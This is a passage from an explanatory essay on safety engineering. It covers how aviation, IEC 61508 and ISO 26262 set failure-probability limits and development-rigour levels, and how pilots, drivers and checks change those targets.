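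To find the class, engineers ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions, such as showing the pilots their airspeed, stopped or went wrong, before they look at how the equipment works. The answer depends on the phase of flight, the weather and what else still works. For example, *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) lists the loss of all cockpit displays as potentially catastrophic when the pilots are flying on instruments. The class doesn't depend on whether the law requires the equipment. According to the FAA, compulsory equipment such as position lights may have only minor failure conditions, while an optional autopilot can have catastrophic ones.

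The permitted probability is 100 times lower for a catastrophic failure than for a hazardous one, and regulators and manufacturers have disagreed about where to draw the line. Since "multiple" deaths means two or more, "a small number" should mean one. The FAA proposed that definition in 2022, but Airbus, Boeing and others objected that it was too restrictive. Canada's regulator wanted a stricter rule, under which any death would count as catastrophic. The FAA rejected the Canadian proposal in the preamble to its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), and left "small number" undefined. Manufacturers have interpreted the term differently depending on the size of the aeroplane, the number of people on board and the size of the fleet. The FAA will continue to accept this, which leaves manufacturers some room to argue that a failure is hazardous rather than catastrophic.

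Regulators also choose how many classes to use. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) had only three, and the middle one covered probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. That class could include both a failure that made the crew somewhat busier and one that overwhelmed them, and manufacturers had to agree on a suitable probability with the agency each time. European regulators kept a separate hazardous class, which the FAA added to its own rule in 2024.

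The limits are approximate. Each includes the words "on the order of", which the FAA takes to allow a factor of two at 10⁻⁵ and a factor of three at 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. A calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can therefore count as extremely improbable. The FAA allows this margin because engineers rarely know the failure rates of parts precisely enough to justify an exact limit.

### Where one in a billion comes from

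The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's history, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that system faults should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ an hour.

Concorde's standard applied that limit to all catastrophic failure conditions together. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft proved onerous and somewhat impractical, however. When the regulators carried the standard over to other aircraft, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

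10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The calculation starts from a rounded estimate of the historical accident rate, and accounts of it differ. Vincent puts the worldwide rate in the 1970s at about four accidents per million hours. A tenth of that would be four per ten million, which regulators tightened to one per ten million because they wanted aviation to become safer. In the FAA's account, new aircraft only had to match the existing record, while in Vincent's they had to be four times as safe. The two accounts may be based on different kinds of accident. In either case, the regulators started from the risk passengers already faced, whereas HSE asked what risk people would tolerate.

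The share of a tenth is also a rough estimate, but it matters less than the third assumption, that there are 100 catastrophic failure conditions. That number is purely a convention. The number on a real aircraft depends partly on how finely engineers divide the conditions. They could count "loss of control" as one condition or five, and counting it as five makes the total allowance for losing control five times as large. Dividing the allowance equally is also a convention, because some conditions are much harder to prevent than others.

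Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption changed | Limit for each condition |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ |
| Four accidents per million hours instead of one | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A fifth of accidents due to systems instead of a tenth | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 500 catastrophic conditions instead of 100 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An aircraft with 500 catastrophic conditions, each at the usual limit, would have a total rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. That is half the rate the British regulators started with for severe accidents from all causes. But many conditions are probably well below the limit, since it is a maximum.

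The FAA no longer relies on the derivation to justify the number. It has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under them have been acceptably safe in service. This is a good argument for the whole method, which combines the numbers with backup systems and engineering judgement, but it can't show that 10⁻⁹ is better than 10⁻⁸. Vincent adds that nobody systematically checks the assumptions of a safety assessment over an aircraft's working life, although investigators may re-examine them after an accident.

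The figures are for judging hazards whose rates engineers can estimate statistically, such as wear in a part. The FAA warns that they are not its goals or expectations for accident rates. Multiplying 10⁻⁹ by the number of catastrophic conditions does not predict how often an aircraft will crash, because it leaves out most pilot errors and the software mistakes that the FAA handles through development rules.

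### Flight hours and fleets

The probability per flight hour is an average over the whole fleet. It is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the working lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Engineers usually calculate the probability for one typical flight and divide it by the flight's length in hours.

Dividing the probability of failure per flight by the flight's length can understate the risk from equipment that is needed only briefly. Suppose a system is needed only for landing and fails dangerously on one landing in 100 million. On a ten-hour flight, this calculation would give 10⁻⁹ per hour, although the passengers face the same danger at landing as on a one-hour flight. The FAA therefore tells engineers to divide by one hour in such cases, however long the flight is. The result here is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times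 the limit for a catastrophic condition.

The verbal definitions depend on the fleet as well:

- A probable condition will occur at least once in the life of each aircraft.
- A remote one is unlikely to happen to any given aircraft but may happen several times across a number of them.
- An extremely remote one may happen a few times in the lives of all aircraft of the type.
- An extremely improbable one should not happen to any of them.

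Whether 10⁻⁹ is low enough to meet the last definition depends on how many aircraft the company sells. Say that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75,000 hours in all:

| Aircraft of the type | Total flight hours | Expected occurrences of one condition at 10⁻⁹ | Expected occurrences of 100 such conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 million | 0.0075 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 75 million | 0.075 | 7.5 |
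| 10,000 | 750 million | 0.75 | 75 |

With 10,000 aircraft, a single failure condition at the numerical limit is slightly more likely than not to occur at least once. The numerical limit would then be looser than the verbal one, under which the FAA asks for convincing evidence that the condition will not occur during the lives of all the aircraft under the certificate. A manufacturer with a fleet this large should therefore aim for a lower probability. With 100 aircraft, the numerical limit is stricter than the verbal one.

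The agency's original aim was even broader, that an extremely improbable condition should not occur on any large aeroplane of any type. But it certifies one type at a time, so ten types with 1,000 aircraft each get ten separate assessments, even though together they fly as many hours as one type with 10,000 aircraft.

### No catastrophe from a single failure

Under the FAA's rule, a catastrophic condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. Designers must therefore assume that any one component can fail on any flight, whatever its calculated failure rate, and design the aircraft to survive that failure.

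Consider two designs for a valve whose failure would be catastrophic. The first has one valve, with a calculated failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. The second has two independent valves, each with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, and the aircraft needs only one of them. If the crew confirms that both work before each one-hour flight, the chance that both fail during the flight is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

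The two designs have the same calculated risk, but the FAA would reject the first and could accept the second because their failure rates can't be known equally well. A few million hours of service would give a decent estimate of a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, but no realistic record could confirm a rate of 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) says that service experience without the failure may be extensive but "can never be enough".

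The second design depends on the valves being independent. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. Two valves therefore count as one if they share a power supply, if a mechanic could make the same mistake on both, or if they are so close together that one fire would destroy both.

During the 2024 revision, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator challenged the principle in a neighbouring rule, which covers the effects of system failures on the aircraft's structure. They wanted the rule to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing wanted to keep them in. The FAA kept them because it has long held that nobody can show that a single failure is extremely improbable.

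There are narrow exceptions. Engineers may disregard a single failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, but the FAA does not let them use probabilities to argue this. They also need not consider a single failure in combination with weather or other operating conditions that are extremely remote. Separate rules cover some dangers, such as fragments from a burst engine rotor.

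Evacuation equipment and emergency lighting are also exempt, because evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define scenarios whose probability a manufacturer could calculate. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for this equipment.

### When a calculation is not enough

A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not prove compliance, even for a combination of several independent failures. If experience suggests that the failure condition can occur, the FAA does not accept it as extremely improbable. Engineers must also justify their data and assumptions. If they cannot validate an important assumption, as often happens with new technology, they must add a margin to the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were somewhat wrong. Service data may later justify relaxing the margin, for example by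 allowing longer intervals between checks.

In other cases, engineers don't need a calculation. The FAA considers ordinary industry practice good enough for minor failure conditions. If a system is very simple and conventional, engineers may sometimes judge even a catastrophic condition extremely improbable based on the system's backups and the record of similar systems. Detailed calculations are mainly for complex systems with hazardous or catastrophic failure conditions.

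Fire protection in the cargo hold shows why the agency does not rely on multiplication alone. The FAA lets manufacturers assume 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ cargo fires per flight hour. If every fire would be catastrophic without the protection, the same division that gives a PFD in IEC 61508 gives

10⁻⁹ ÷ (3.5 × 10⁻⁸) = 0.03

By this calculation, the protection could be out of order on about one flight in 35. The FAA separately requires that, where such protection has no backup, any single failure that disables it must meet the requirements for a major condition, which means a probability of about 10⁻⁵ an hour or less. This rule prevents a manufacturer from using the rarity of fires to justify poor protection.

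### Hidden failures

A backup can fail unnoticed while it is not in use. The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing detects it or alerts anyone when it occurs. While the second of the two valves is stuck and nobody knows, one more failure could be catastrophic.

The FAA tightened its rules on latent failures in 2024, after weak standards for them had contributed to accidents and incidents. It acknowledged that its earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying an aeroplane on which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Designers must now eliminate significant latent failures, which are those that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, where practical. Otherwise they must minimize the time such a failure can stay hidden. The FAA prefers automatic checks, for example at every power-up, to maintenance inspections at long intervals.

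The strictest limits apply where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer first has to show that adding a monitor or another backup is impractical. The pair must then pass three tests:

- The probability that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000.
- With the hidden failure already present, the probability of the catastrophe must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
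- The two together must still meet the limit of 10⁻⁹.

The FAA's simplest example combines a latency of 1 in 1,000 with a residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the hidden failure is present, of 10⁻⁶ an hour:

1/1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹

If the residual risk is 10⁻⁵, the hidden failure may be present only one time in 10,000. Other pairs give the same product and still fail:

| Probability that the hidden failure is present | Residual risk per flight hour | Product | Result |
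|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | Fails, because the hidden failure is too common |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | Fails, because the residual risk is too high |

The separate limits matter because an average hides differences between aircraft. In the last row, nearly every aircraft is sound, so the fleet's average risk is tiny. But passengers on the one aircraft in 100,000 with the hidden failure face a risk of 10⁻⁴ an hour, 100,000 times the limit for the average. The first limit, by contrast, stops a manufacturer from relying on one extremely reliable part while its backup is often broken.

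Engineers calculate the probability that a hidden failure is present by multiplying its failure rate by the time between checks. In one FAA example, a hidden failure has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour and crews or mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the probability is 4 in 1,000. The second failure has a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, so the combined probability is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, which is below the 10⁻⁹ limit. The design still doesn't comply, because the hidden failure's probability exceeds its own limit of 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would bring it down to that limit.

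The FAA uses the peak probability instead of the average, so this formula omits the division by two in the PFD formula for the gas drum's shutdown. This makes the FAA's method twice as strict for the same part.

The FAA had first proposed to write the 1-in-1,000 limit into the rule for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if four or five failures had to coincide before anything serious happened. The FAA agreed, and for most latent failures, meeting the limit is now only one accepted way for a manufacturer to show that they won't stay hidden for long. Meeting it could sometimes do harm, because mechanics who had to take apart complicated equipment beside the runway for frequent checks might put it back together wrongly. The FAA would rather they did this work less often, in a workshop.

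### Looser limits for small aeroplanes

So far, the harm has largely determined the target. For small aeroplanes, the FAA also takes account of the kind of aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), which the agency still lists as active, has four sets of limits:

| Typical aeroplane | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class I: one piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
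| Class II: several piston engines or any turbine engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Class III: over 6,000 pounds | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Class IV: commuter aeroplanes | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

All four limits in the last column count as "extremely improbable", although the highest is a thousand times the lowest. For commuter aeroplanes, the term still means that the condition should never occur on any aircraft of the type, but the FAA says that the condition may be more likely for the other classes.

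The first reason for the looser limits is the accident record. The derivation for Class I has the same three steps as Concorde's, with different numbers:

| Step | Concorde and later airliners | Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per flight hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Share due to systems | 10% | 10% |
| Assumed catastrophic conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Limit for each condition | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

The rate of 10⁻⁴ is for fatal accidents in poor visibility, where small aeroplanes depend most on their instruments. The accident rate is a hundred times higher and the assumed number of conditions is ten times smaller, so the limit is a thousand times looser. The number of conditions is less fixed here, since the FAA says that a small aeroplane with considerably more than ten catastrophic conditions may need a stricter limit. An aeroplane can also move up a class if it flies unusually high, fast or far.

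The difference in size between the aircraft does not account for the gap. Compare a small aeroplane with four people on board and an airliner with 200, each with one catastrophic condition at its limit that kills everyone:

| | People on board | Limit per flight hour | Expected deaths per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aeroplane | 4 | 10⁻⁶ | 4,000 |
| Airliner | 200 | 10⁻⁹ | 200 |

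The airliner carries 50 times as many people as the small aeroplane, but its failure-probability limit is 1,000 times stricter. The limits therefore allow the small aeroplane 20 times as many expected deaths per flight hour, even when every death counts equally.

The second reason is cost. Most accidents in small aeroplanes come from pilots' decisions, often because they have lost track of the terrain or the weather. Moving maps, terrain warnings and better displays can help, but owners have to be able to afford them. If the FAA required this equipment to be as reliable as an airliner's, many owners would fly without it.

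Suppose pilots of one type of aeroplane fly into hillsides ten times per million hours. A terrain display prevents five of these crashes but causes one by misleading the pilot, so it saves four aircraft per million hours. Its failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour is a thousand times the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹. A regulator that insisted on that limit would reject the display even though it makes flying safer.

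This argument works only if the cheaper equipment prevents more accidents than it causes. As evidence, the FAA cites a study of its Capstone programme in Alaska, which tried out new cockpit electronics, and reports a significant safety benefit and fewer accidents. It adds that many installations would have been too expensive without the four classes. The guidance includes no accident figures, and even if better equipment did reduce accidents, that would not show how much the looser limits contributed. The FAA also cites a study by the safety foundation of a pilots' association, which found that modern cockpits help but that training has to keep up.

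A small aircraft does not always get a looser limit. In 2021, Vincent reported that Europe's aviation regulator planned to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

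## Severity and development rigour for design faults

Engineers can estimate how often a valve wears out, but they have no comparable estimate for mistakes in software. Besides varying the permitted failure rate, aviation regulators and the IEC therefore require developers to specify, build and check software more thoroughly when more depends on it.

### Why software has no wear-out rate

Engineers can run a thousand identical motors, count the breakdowns and expect about the same failure rate from the next thousand. But if a thousand copies of an ordinary program start in the same state and receive the same inputs, they will all work or all fail.

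A software fault is present from the first day and never gets worse. How often it causes a failure depends on where the program runs, as with the agent that misread one way of writing micrograms.

Developers can't list the design faults in a finished program and add up their failure rates, because they would have corrected any fault they knew about.

Trying every possible input would expose many design faults, and the FAA still accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems. Such testing may be impossible or impractical for complex systems. A program with only two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take nearly 600,000 years to test at a million tests a second. Testing a sample is feasible, but it can't confirm very low failure rates in a realistic time.

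For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible effects, the more rigorous this work must be.

### Levels A to E in aircraft software

The usual rules for airborne software are in DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft first identifies the worst failure condition that the software could cause or contribute to. That condition sets the software's level:

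| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something developers must show, such as that the software's requirements comply with those of the wider system. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European regulator EASA, tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their level. They have more freedom in how they do so, because the activities described in DO-178C are only suggestions.

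*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, lists the objectives level by level. Its list matches the counts, with seven new objectives from Level C to Level B and thirteen more that need independence. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives for Level A. The rise to 71 does not mean the rules became much stricter. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), the revisers wanted to improve the text "without raising the bar". They spelled out some objectives that had been implicit in the old text and covered new topics, such as data files that configure the software.

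The largest step is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, developers mainly show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements and handles abnormal inputs. At Level C, they must also break those requirements down into detailed ones and check the source code against them. Level A adds only two objectives to those of Level B, but requires independence for twelve more.

Independence means that someone other than the author does the checking, sometimes with the help of a tool. If a programmer reads "below 400 feet" as height above sea level when the requirement means height above the ground, and she also writes the test, the test will contain the same misreading and the program will pass. A colleague may read the requirement correctly, but he may also make the same mistake, especially if the sentence is ambiguous and both had the same training. Nobody can therefore multiply their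 error rates as they would the failure rates of two separate valves.

### How test coverage changes with the level

Developers base their tests of aircraft software on its requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercise. The coverage requirement is stricter at higher software levels.

Imagine a rule that lets an aircraft's thrust reversers open, to slow it after landing, if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. Four tests are enough for the strictest kind of coverage:

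| Test | Lever pulled | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Reversers should open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Level C requires statement coverage, so the tests must run every statement in the code. Test 1 alone can do that here. Level B adds decision coverage, so the rule must come out true in one test and false in another, and tests 1 and 2 are enough. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), so the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. Tests 1 and 2 show this for the lever, 1 and 3 for the left wheels, and 3 and 4 for the right wheels.

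If the programmer forgot the right wheels, the code would pass tests 1 and 2, and only test 4 would expose the mistake. A good tester at Level B would probably include test 4 anyway, but the coverage rule does not require it. MC/DC also needs far fewer tests than trying every combination. For a rule with ten conditions, it may need only 11 tests instead of 1,024.

The computer scientist Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, reports the view that the main benefit of MC/DC is that it makes developers write very detailed requirements. The tests have to come from the requirements, so developers can't reach full coverage without that detail. This seems plausible, and if it is right, the coverage figure is largely a by-product of the work that makes the software safer. None of the four tests would reveal that the rule itself was bad.

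### Systematic capability in IEC 61508

IEC's counterpart to the software level is systematic capability, which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. It grades a part of a safety system, such as a program or a controller, by how well its developers have guarded against built-in mistakes. A contributor to *What do we know about software reliability?*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, calls it a "non-numerical quality". An item needs at least SC 3 to serve in a SIL 3 function. Developers can claim a higher grade by using more of the listed techniques, an idea the contributor considers "sort of right".

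The lists grade each technique by SIL. In the second edition, IEC highly recommends full statement coverage from SIL 2, full branch coverage from SIL 3 and full MC/DC only at SIL 4. A developer must justify omitting a highly recommended technique. The draft third edition of Part 1 adds minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess the system.

In aviation, software that can cause a catastrophe is normally developed to Level A, however rare the circumstances. But IEC derives the required capability from the SIL, which depends on both the severity of the accident and how often it would happen without protection. The function that prevents the fatal tank collapse (SIL 1) could therefore use less carefully developed software than the one that prevents the hose injury (SIL 2).

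People often use "SIL 3" for both the requirement and the product that is supposed to meet it. The third edition's clearer wording should reduce this confusion. IEC also extends the requirements for software to achieve SC 3 and SC 4.

### From careful development to a failure rate

A SIL target covers the whole safety function, including its software. In the draft of Part 1, IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still allows engineers to claim that a function has achieved its target failure rate if they have met all the requirements. Written out, the argument is:

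1. The calculated rate of random failures is within the target.
2. The developers have met every requirement for avoiding and controlling systematic faults.
3. Systems developed in this way have so few systematic failures that the total, random and systematic, stays within the target.
4. The function therefore meets its target.

Engineers can check the random failure rate against data on similar parts, and an assessor can check from the documents whether the developers met the requirements. But it is an unstated assumption that careful development makes the rate of failures from design faults low enough, and IEC says that rate generally cannot be quantified. IEC supports the requirements with industry experience and judgement.

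The shutdown for the drum by the walkway may fail on at most 5 in 10,000 demands. If hardware accounts for 4 of those failures, only 1 is left for design mistakes. But if SIL 3 development in fact produces programs that fail on 10 in 10,000 demands, the total is 14, nearly three times the limit, and the documents would look the same. A company with 1,000 such drums would see about 20 demands on the shutdowns a year, and so one software failure in 50 years, which means it would probably never find out that the assumption about SIL 3 development was wrong.

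The clause can be read more charitably as only a rule for assessors. The IEC writes that the target "can be considered to be achieved", much as a driving licence entitles someone to drive even though nobody has measured their accident rate. On this reading the argument is consistent, but the target does not estimate how often the function will fail.

The FAA's method leaves software mistakes out of the probability calculation, but it similarly assumes that Level A development makes catastrophic mistakes rare enough for the aircraft as a whole.

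### Evidence that more rigour means fewer failures

Johnson, in lecture notes on safety integrity levels, calls the reasoning circular. Developers follow a recommended process because they can't measure the software's failure rate, but they may not be able to measure whether the process succeeds either. *Software Safety Arguments* explains why software failure data are so poor. Failures are hard to detect in accidents, companies treat the data as commercially sensitive, and the required failure rates are extremely low. The paper also mentions some evidence that software developed under a prescribed process does not always reach the required level.

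The standards give reason to doubt that more rigorous development reduces failures as much as the targets require. EN 50128, a European standard for railway software, prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, so those measures can't account for the tenfold difference in permitted failure rates. In aviation, the permitted probability of a catastrophic condition is 100 times lower than that of a hazardous one, but the software must meet only two more objectives and pass twelve more independent checks. The extra work may well prevent mistakes, but it is very unlikely to make them 100 times rarer.

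Developers do have some data on the number of mistakes. According to Ladkin (2005), he and three other specialists, including the safety researcher John McDermid, agreed in 2004 that good practice leaves less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. That is a density of defects, and converting it into a failure rate requires knowing how often each defect takes effect:

| | Defects | Each one causes a failure | Failures per hour |
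|---|---|---|---|
| Program X | 20 | once in 10 million hours | 0.000002 |
| Program Y | 1 | once in 1,000 hours | 0.001 |

In this invented case, the program with 20 times as many defects fails 500 times less often.

Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the implicit argument of DO-178C to find the reasons behind it. In many places they found no explanation of why a set of objectives was sufficient, and could write only that meeting the objectives was enough. The committee behind the standard had agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary, but its members agreed much less about why, and least about which objectives should apply at each level.

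The best reply is the service record. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reports that in the 22 years after DO-178B appeared, no aircraft was lost in passenger service because of a software failure. He calls this "comforting and surprising", since there were still no public experimental data on whether the rules work. Rushby, in *Explaining Software Certification*, extends the point to trains and nuclear power, but suspects that certification has worked less well for medical devices.

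This is good evidence that something in aviation keeps software accidents rare, but weak evidence for any particular objective, because nobody has built a comparable fleet without the rules. Experienced teams, backup systems and pilots also contribute to the record. In 2005, for example, a software fault on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth let a navigation unit use data from an accelerometer that had failed years earlier. The aircraft pitched up sharply, but the crew took over and landed safely, so the flight does not appear in a count of lost aircraft.

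Rushby cites the incident in a 2007 version of *Scientific Certification* and suggests that current practices may be insufficient without a good safety culture, which the standards leave implicit. Daniels concludes that if engineers don't know why the method works, they could drop the part that matters. The record therefore supports keeping the whole practice in aviation, but gives much less support for copying aviation's list of objectives into another industry and expecting the same failure rate.

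### Accidents in which nothing failed

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises a more basic objection, most fully in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that many accidents in complex systems come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. In her view, safety depends on how the whole system controls its hazards, so making each part more reliable may not help.

Older safety engineering had good reason to concentrate on parts. Many of its methods come from chemical plants and refineries that were once fairly simple and manually controlled (Thomas, 2017). Problems there usually had physical causes, such as a corroded pipe or a sticking valve.

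A landing at Warsaw in 1993 fits Leveson's description better. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway with a tailwind. Its software kept the thrust reversers shut until both main landing gear legs carried weight, and the left leg touched down about nine seconds after the right. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The rule was meant to stop a reverser from opening in flight, which can be catastrophic. One had opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 two years earlier, and all 223 people on board died. More coverage testing would only have confirmed that the Airbus software implemented its rule correctly.

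Defenders of DO-178C can answer that it was never supposed to find bad requirements. Holloway and Graydon stress that the standard is meant to produce correct software, which is safe only if the separate safety assessment has supplied the right requirements. They write that some critics seem unaware of this division. The FAA also tells manufacturers to look for interactions, because several conditions that are minor or major by themselves can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. Its definition of a failure condition includes the effects of mistakes in the requirements as well as those of broken parts.

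This answers the criticism that aviation ignores interactions, but finding them all remains difficult. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) expected the task to get harder as aircraft systems became more integrated. Holloway and Graydon also doubt that developers can always keep safety assessment separate from software development.

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from a single sensor. The software was meeting its requirements. The good record that Daniels described survives if only departures from requirements count as software failures, but counting this way can leave out both crashes, so it serves passengers poorly.

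### What a level on software means

Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists failure rates beside the software levels in its *DO-178C Guidance*. These rates are limits for failure conditions on the aircraft, but a reader could mistake them for failure rates of the software itself and conclude that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because the available methods did not give results that deserved confidence.

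An engineer who buys a controller with SC 3 software therefore knows roughly how its developers worked and which functions it may serve. She can't conclude that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, or that it is ten times as reliable as an SC 2 product. The grade is still useful for choosing between the two products, as long as she doesn't multiply it by the failure rates of valves and sensors.

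By contrast, the 1% failure rate of the hospital's pump-setting agent is a measurement. It is valid for the mix of orders on which the hospital tested the agent, and it doesn't indicate how carefully anyone built it.

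## How people, guards and redundancy change the target

An agent that gets one pump setting in a hundred wrong need not harm one patient in a hundred. A nurse may notice the mistake, or the pump may refuse the dose. For any one kind of accident,

rate of harm = rate of dangerous failures × share of them that nothing stops

The tolerable rate applies to the harm, so if a check stops nine in ten of an agent's dangerous failures, the agent may make ten times as many as it could without the check. Engineers combine the layers of protection around a gas drum in the same way, by multiplying their probabilities of failure. Both calculations assume that failures are independent, so the check must not fail for the same reason as the agent.

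### Drivers who can take over

Car makers include the driver when they set a target. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least demanding, to D. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). For each hazard in each driving situation, engineers choose three grades:

| Grade | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
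|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is the chance that the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, such as driving fast on a highway. It doesn't depend on how often the equipment fails. Controllability is how well the driver or other people nearby can avoid the harm by reacting in time.

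The standard combines the grades using a look-up table, but adding them gives the same result as long as none is 0. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. Making a failure one grade easier to control therefore lowers the level as much as making the injury one grade milder. A potentially fatal hazard (3) can be rated QM if the situation is rare (2) and the driver can easily cope (1), since the sum is only 6.

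Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied this method to equipment that steers a car to keep it in its lane. They did the work for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In one of their hazards, the system steers too little, and the car drifts off a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h and hits a solid obstacle. Their ratings depend on what the driver is doing:

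| | Attentive driver | Inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C1 | C3 |
| Sum | 8 | 10 |
| Level | B | D |

The car, the road and the crash are the same, so the two-level difference comes from the driver. For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 suggests a maximum of 10⁻⁷ an hour at level B and 10⁻⁸ at level D. Relying on an inattentive driver therefore makes the hardware target ten times stricter and the development requirements stricter too.

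Both columns apply to cars with the same official degree of automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. The analysts split this category in two because drivers were reportedly misusing such systems. They cite a study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a lane warning, and others in which drivers needed around 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 120 km/h, a car travels 23 metres in the first case and 333 in the second. To claim level B for such a car, a manufacturer must design it to keep the driver engaged, not just put a warning in the owner's manual.

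An attentive driver does not help against every hazard. If the system steers too hard, the analysts rate the same highway situation C3 even for an engaged driver, so it stays at level D. They assumed that the system's steering force had no limit. A limit might let the driver overpower the system, but it could also prevent the system from following sharper curves. For cars that drive themselves with no driver watching the road, the analysts rate every hazard in the study at level D.

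### Credit for pilots

Aircraft makers can take similar credit for pilots. Under the FAA circular, the crew's ability to notice a failure and limit its effects can lower the failure's severity class, although it must not replace sound design. Engineers have to check three points with pilots and other specialists:

- The aircraft gives the necessary warning in all the relevant situations.
- The crew will recognise the warning.
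- The crew can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time, without exceptional skill or strength.

The agency does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Engineers may assume that the crew responds correctly if the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive. The analysis therefore either treats the crew's response as certain or gives it no credit. The gas drum calculation used a one-in-ten chance that the operator would fail to act on the alarm. This figure was rough, but it included operator error in the result.

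Treating the response as certain can change the target a great deal. Suppose a failure would be catastrophic if the crew did nothing, but the manufacturer classes it as major because the crew will deal with it. The permitted probability rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If the equipment fails at the new limit, the old limit still holds for the catastrophe only if

share of crews that fail to cope = 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 1 in 10,000

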